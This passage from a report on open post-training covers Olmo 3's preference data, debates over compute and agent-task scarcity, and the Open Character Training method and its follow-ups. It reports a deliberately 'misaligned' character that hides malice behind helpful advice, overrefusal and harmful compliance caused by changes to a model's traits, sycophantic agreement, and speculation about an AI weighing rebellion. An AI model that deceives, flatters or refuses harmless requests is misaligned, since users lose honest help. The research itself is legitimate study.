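The size rule can't fully explain the loss of safety, even though nobody checks whether the larger model's answer is safe. Goodfire saw the same loss with Tülu 3's comparisons, all of which GPT-4o had rated. Cheap labels can raise the average score while rewarding behaviour the developers never wanted, so someone still has to notice this and decide what the data should reward. In September 2026, Ai2 said the work had been possible because Goodfire could read the individual answers, change one part of the training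 and compare the result with Ai2's own intermediate models. Outside researchers can't do this when a company keeps its comparisons private.

### Lambert's argument about computing power

In January 2025, Lambert was optimistic about access, writing in Interconnects' *The state of post training 2025* that post-training had become easier to study and that cheaper alternatives existed. By November 2026, Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, described how post-training had gone in 18 months from a fairly light process to the main source of progress at the frontier. He concluded that complete frontier post-training is becoming inaccessible to most people, based partly on an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training uses 55 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing power, and that pretraining's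 share has fallen from 67 to 7 percent since early 2024.

The tasks explain much of the increase. Lambert cites Microsoft's figures for a million attempts at tasks during one day of reinforcement learning. The median attempt took two minutes and a single reply when the task was following an instruction, compared with 93 minutes and 249 turns for a software engineering task. The model has to make many such attempts before it learns much.

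If Lambert is right, better comparisons will not bring an outsider to the frontier, because the outsider would lack the computing power for the reinforcement learning that follows. Olmo 3.1 fits this account well, because Ai2 could make as many comparisons as it wanted but ran out of computing power.

But some of that computing power goes into applying preferences. Lambert says that reinforcement learning now relies heavily on language models as graders wherever no program can check the answer. For open-ended chat, Ai2 had Qwen3 32B score each of Olmo 3's answers between 0 and 1. This required no new comparisons, but it trained Olmo 3 towards whatever answers Qwen3 32B scores highly. A developer who wants to train towards different preferences needs a different grader, and needs human judgments at least to check it. A mistake in those judgments wastes more computing power as the run gets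 longer.

The estimate deserves some caution because it covers only two companies, its later quarters are projections, and it measures what the companies spend, which may be more than the training requires. Better software can also lower the cost. Between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, Ai2 made its system generate answers more than three times as fast, and cut the reinforcement learning time for its 7-billion-weight Think model from about 15 days to six. Lambert calls the problem solvable with enough funding and commitment. He now runs Trillium Labs, a post-training non-profit, so he has a professional interest in that funding.

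His claim is also about complete post-training at the frontier, and he says that companies increasingly sell the post-training of smaller, specialised models. Many organisations that could never pay for a frontier run can afford a $2,300 DPO job on a 32-billion-weight model. For them, the comparisons can still be harder to get than the computing power.

### Hall's argument about tasks

Hall (2026), who works at Open Athena, the developer of the fully open Marin models, argues in *There is no posttraining data commons* that the shortage is instead in data for training agents. Pretraining developers were lucky, he argues, because people had spent decades writing Wikipedia, answering questions online and publishing code, and Common Crawl had been archiving the web since 2007. Developers only had to clean up the data. Post-training for agents needs tasks instead of documents, and hardly anyone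 has been storing those.

Hall says a task has four parts: a world to act in, an intent, tools, and a grader that decides how well the result meets the intent. The model must also be able to restart from exactly the same point. Most human work leaves no record from which to build such a task, because the situation has changed by the time the work is over. Software is the main exception, since programmers keep old versions of their code, describe the changes they want and write tests.

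Even there, little of the material can be converted into usable tasks. SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, started from about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 Python projects. Only 11,407 came with a clear intent and a test, and only 2,294 of those would still run. OpenAI later hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, and they flagged more than two-thirds for serious faults. A later audit found that about a sixth of the 500 tasks OpenAI kept were also broken. Hall compares the work to manufacturing because the missing information may never have been written down.

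Preference comparisons are much simpler than agent tasks because they need no tools or reconstructed environment. People also leave records of their preferences without being asked, and Spangher and colleagues gathered 317 million such judgments. By Hall's standard, preference data comes closer to having a commons than agent tasks do, although much of it is noisy and covers only the subjects people happen to discuss.

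Hall's grader brings preferences back in. A passing test means the code works, but a project's maintainers may still dislike how it does so. Outside software, tests are rarer, and someone has to define a good result before a model can practise. If tasks with graders are the scarce resource, they are scarce partly because they require the same human judgment that goes into a comparison.

Language models can now write some of the missing tasks. For Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, Ai2 had models rewrite coding problems, solve them and write the tests, and kept the problems whose solutions passed more than 80 percent of those tests. To teach tool use, Ai2 also had models invent 200,000 conversations, including the tools' replies, and collected only about 29,000 with real tools. Ai2 has published all of this, along with some 100,000 prompts and graders for reinforcement learning. Most of these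 tasks are short, however, and simulated tools may work more reliably than real ones. SWE-bench's yield may also understate how many tasks are usable for training, since a benchmark has to be fair to every model, while a training set can probably tolerate some broken tasks.

How much the shortage matters depends on the aim. A company that wants an agent to use a hospital's booking system needs a copy of that system where the agent can make mistakes. The clinic that wants earlier referrals needs only patients' questions, two answers to each, and a nurse who can say which is right.

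## Open Character Training: a small team changes a model's character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave small open-weight models new characters, meaning the manner and apparent values that run through a model's answers on any subject. They described the behaviour they wanted in writing and had a model produce the comparisons from the description. This is one option for someone who wants a model to become more candid or less flattering. Labelling comparisons by model size, as Ai2 did for much of Olmo 3's data, doesn't help with that.

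Anthropic began training its models' character with Claude 3, and OpenAI trains its models to follow a public document called the Model Spec. Neither company has published its full method, which makes it hard for outsiders to study how such training affects safety. Maiya, a student at Cambridge, built the first open version of character training with three co-authors from Ai2, Anthropic and MATS, a research programme in AI alignment. They used 11 characters, including humorous, sycophantic and loving ones, and a "misaligned" one that hides malice behind helpful-looking advice. They trained each character into three models that their makers had already turned into assistants (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B), producing 33 models.

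### From a written trait to a pair of answers

Each character starts as a constitution, a list of about ten statements in the first person. The "flourishing" character, which puts the good of humanity first, has 15. One of them commits the assistant to reading every question charitably and trusting people's intentions until it has a reason not to. For each statement, the team wrote five questions whose answers might show the trait, and Llama 3.3 70B generated 45 more. The team added these to LIMA, a public set of prompts.

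In one question from the paper, a patient wants to convince a doctor that an MRI scan is unnecessary. Before character training, the Llama model replied, "I can't advise you on how to deceive your doctor." In a training pair, that reply would be the rejected answer, because the model wrongly assumed that a reluctant patient wanted to lie.

The preferred answer comes from a stronger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which receives the constitution in a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation). The team also supplied the first words of GLM's reasoning so that it would begin by going over its traits. The paper doesn't print GLM's answers, but Llama's reply after DPO gives a good idea of them. That reply suggests asking the doctor why the scan is needed and whether there are alternatives, and talking openly about worries such as claustrophobia or cost.

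Before training, the team removed the system prompt and the reasoning, leaving only the question and the two answers. The model therefore learns to give the charitable answer without being told to. The team used LoRA at rank 64 and added two terms to the DPO loss. One penalises drift from the reference model at each token, and the other, a small SFT term, keeps the preferred answers likely.

In the last stage, each model trained on text it had generated about itself. It wrote 1,000 replies to each of ten prompts, such as a request for a letter to an earlier version of itself. It also generated 2,000 ten-turn conversations, writing both sides. SFT on these 12,000 texts is meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. In one of the texts, the "nonchalant" Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

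### Whether the character held

Training a character into a model has little advantage over using a system prompt if the character disappears when a user objects to it. Maiya and colleagues had each model answer 500 questions, then answer them again with an added instruction to stop role-playing, worded in eight different ways. A small classifier tried to identify which of the 11 characters the model was expressing in each answer. The trained characters persisted best on average, while those set only by a system prompt often disappeared. Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal state as it generates text, worked well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen.

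In another test, the team put an ordinary answer from the original model into the conversation and asked the trained model to say more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier's score after DPO alone was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After training on reflections, the scores rose to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95.

Keeping a character under pressure is sometimes undesirable. One of the eight instructions is a polite request for a neutral tone, which a user may have good reason to want. A model that stays sarcastic after that request passes the test without doing what the user asked.

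The team also checked whether training for three of the characters had reduced general ability. The table shows percentage scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on TruthfulQA.

| Model and test | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |
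| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the misaligned character caused notable losses, probably because its constitution calls for subtly misleading answers. This understates the losses with the two well-meaning characters, since Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by about seven points with each, several times the margin of error. The tests also left out programming and creative writing.

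### What it cost

The answer written under the constitution always counts as the preferred one, so neither a person nor a model has to judge the pairs, whereas Zephyr's data needed a model judge. For each character, people wrote about ten sentences and 50 questions. *Reflect* (2026) gets comparisons with just as little effort, by pairing a model's first answer with its own revision under a constitution. It trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO on 1,364 such pairs.

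The paper doesn't report which GPUs the team used or for how long, but it says limited computing power restricted the team to models with fewer than 10 billion weights. The training data averaged 6 million tokens for DPO and 8 million for the reflections. At the A100 speeds and prices assumed earlier, one pass through both would cost $1.60 to $3.20 per model, or roughly $50 to $100 for all 33 models. Generating the text costs extra, and GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion weights, is too big for a single GPU in the usual format.

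*Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, one person's replication, used Tinker to train Llama 3.1 8B to play five new characters, including a curious scientist and a principled sceptic. The author spent about $50 on 47 of 440 planned runs before the budget ran out. The author estimates $8 to $10 per character, but $50 for 47 runs is closer to $1 a run, so the estimate may include other costs. Under prompts designed to break the character, the failure rate fell from 65 to 35 percent. The author did not run any standard tests of general ability.

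Testing can take more computing than training. To find out which traits a model favours, Maiya and colleagues offered it two random traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one in its answer without naming it. GLM then judged which trait the model had chosen. They collected 25,000 answers with each of three prompt wordings, so a full test of one trained model takes 75,000 answers and 75,000 judgments. Another replication, the blog post *Open Character Training: Does model size matter?*, used only 2,000 comparisons per model because of limited funds.

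The clinic could use the same method by writing its referral policy as a constitution and having a strong model answer patients' questions according to it. This would produce hundreds of pairs in an afternoon, but a nurse would still have to read a sizable sample, because the strong model may misapply the policy.

### Deciding which traits are right

Lambert (2025), a co-author, writes in *Opening the black box of character training* that it is easy to train a character into a model but difficult to make sure the data matches the intention, since data meant to enforce one personality can go wrong in unexpected ways.

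*Side Effects of Character Training*, an ICML 2026 paper, found that training a model on one character can also change its other traits. It scored each of the 11 released Qwen models against all 11 constitutions using *EigenBench* (2025), in which models judge one another's answers. On average, training on a constitution raised a model's score for that constitution by 156 points, on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. But the sarcastic model gained 140 points for misalignment, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. Every model except the one trained for goodness scored lower on goodness after training, including the loving one.

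The sarcastic constitution contains nothing malicious. Model judges may have misclassified dry irony about a moral dilemma as malicious, although they did not do so when the sarcasm came from a system prompt. Either way, a team that had tested its sarcastic model only for sarcasm would have concluded that the training worked.

*Persona Cartography* (2026) used a modified version of the method to raise and lower the Big Five personality traits. Making Llama less agreeable made it more willing to carry out harmful requests. Making it more agreeable reduced that willingness but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Raising conscientiousness along with agreeableness gave a better balance.

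The phrasing of a constitution matters too. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100, but still to take a good bet when the sure amount was small. They hope that a misaligned but cautious AI would rather accept a deal from people than risk a rebellion. Instead of using DPO, they had the model write answers, and a frozen copy of it that was given the constitution supplied the training signal for each token. This required neither comparisons nor a stronger teacher. On all four models, statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than rules about what to do in a given situation, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. All four models also became more inclined to favour immediate rewards, which was not a goal of the training.

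A team can use these experiments to learn what its constitution does, but not whether it chose the right one. *A List of Research Directions in Character Training*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, still treats it as an open question whether Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec is better.

### Checking without human raters

Anthropic's character training "relies on human researchers closely checking how each trait changes the model's behavior", according to a passage from the company in Lambert's lecture slides. Small teams mostly use models for this. In Maiya and colleagues' work, GLM-4.5-Air wrote the preferred answers, judged which traits the trained models favoured, and judged which answers were more coherent. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that this risks circularity and suggest adding human raters and other judges.

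Another weakness of the pairs is that GLM wrote every preferred answer and the model in training wrote every rejected one. This arrangement did serious harm in He and colleagues' experiments. The blog post on model size describes reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on similar pairs. The resulting model picked up stock phrases and short, repetitive openings, and the author concluded that the reward model had learned to recognise style instead of character.

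*Persona Cartography* dealt with this by having the teacher write both answers, which changed the intended trait more cleanly. Replacing GLM with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher made little difference, so the results probably don't depend on anything particular to GLM. However, a control model also changed, even though its constitution told it not to change on any of the five traits. Its tendency to apologise when a user wrongly disputed a correct answer shifted almost as much as that of the model trained to be agreeable. Without a control, a team could easily mistake an effect of the training process for an effect of its constitution.

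A human reader would also notice faults unrelated to character. In the MRI example, Llama's replies after both stages of training mention radiation exposure as a possible worry, but neither tells the patient that MRI doesn't use the kind of radiation found in X-rays. At the wages assumed earlier, one careful reading of 500 pairs would cost about $1,000, at least ten times the estimated cost of training all 33 models.

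### Larger models and missing records

Alignment researchers care most about leading models, which are far larger than any of these. The blog post on model size compared sycophancy training on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. When a user claimed that the Earth is flat, the small model agreed, while the large one praised the user's curiosity and kept to the facts. The large model's ranking of traits also changed less. But each of the 144 traits came up only about 28 times per model, and the comparison covers only one character.

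Dhoot and colleagues found that model family mattered more than size in models of 9 to 31 billion weights. Both Gemma models learned to behave almost as if the constitution were in front of them, while both Qwen models improved early and then stalled. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research paid for the computing. In the discussion under the LessWrong list, one researcher doubts that one can learn much about a frontier model from results on a 7-billion-weight model without reasoning, and would want to train models close to the frontier, which is beyond the budget of any project described here.

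Leading models also go through much more reinforcement learning after their character training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that rewarding a model for breaking the rules in later training can override its trained character.

Small teams also can't see how a company's model got the character it started with. Qwen's makers had already trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and *Side Effects of Character Training* suggests that almost any further training disturbs these traits. To test this properly, researchers would need the comparisons originally used to train Qwen and the versions of the model saved between training stages.

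Ai2 publishes both for Olmo 3, and researchers have used the saved versions to find when in training a behaviour begins. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found internal patterns linked to character traits within the first 0.22 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining, and that later training suppressed them mainly at the DPO stage. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether models can report that someone has tampered with their internal state. Among the saved versions of Olmo 3.1 32B, the one from after DPO was the first to report tampering with almost no false alarms.

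Outsiders studying a commercial model have to guess how it was trained and rely on whatever access the company sells. *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* aims to explain the character of Claude 3 Opus. The researcher didn't know how Anthropic had trained that model, and instead trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the DPO stage of Maiya and colleagues' method. Once OpenAI closes its training service, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the experiment on GPT-4.1.
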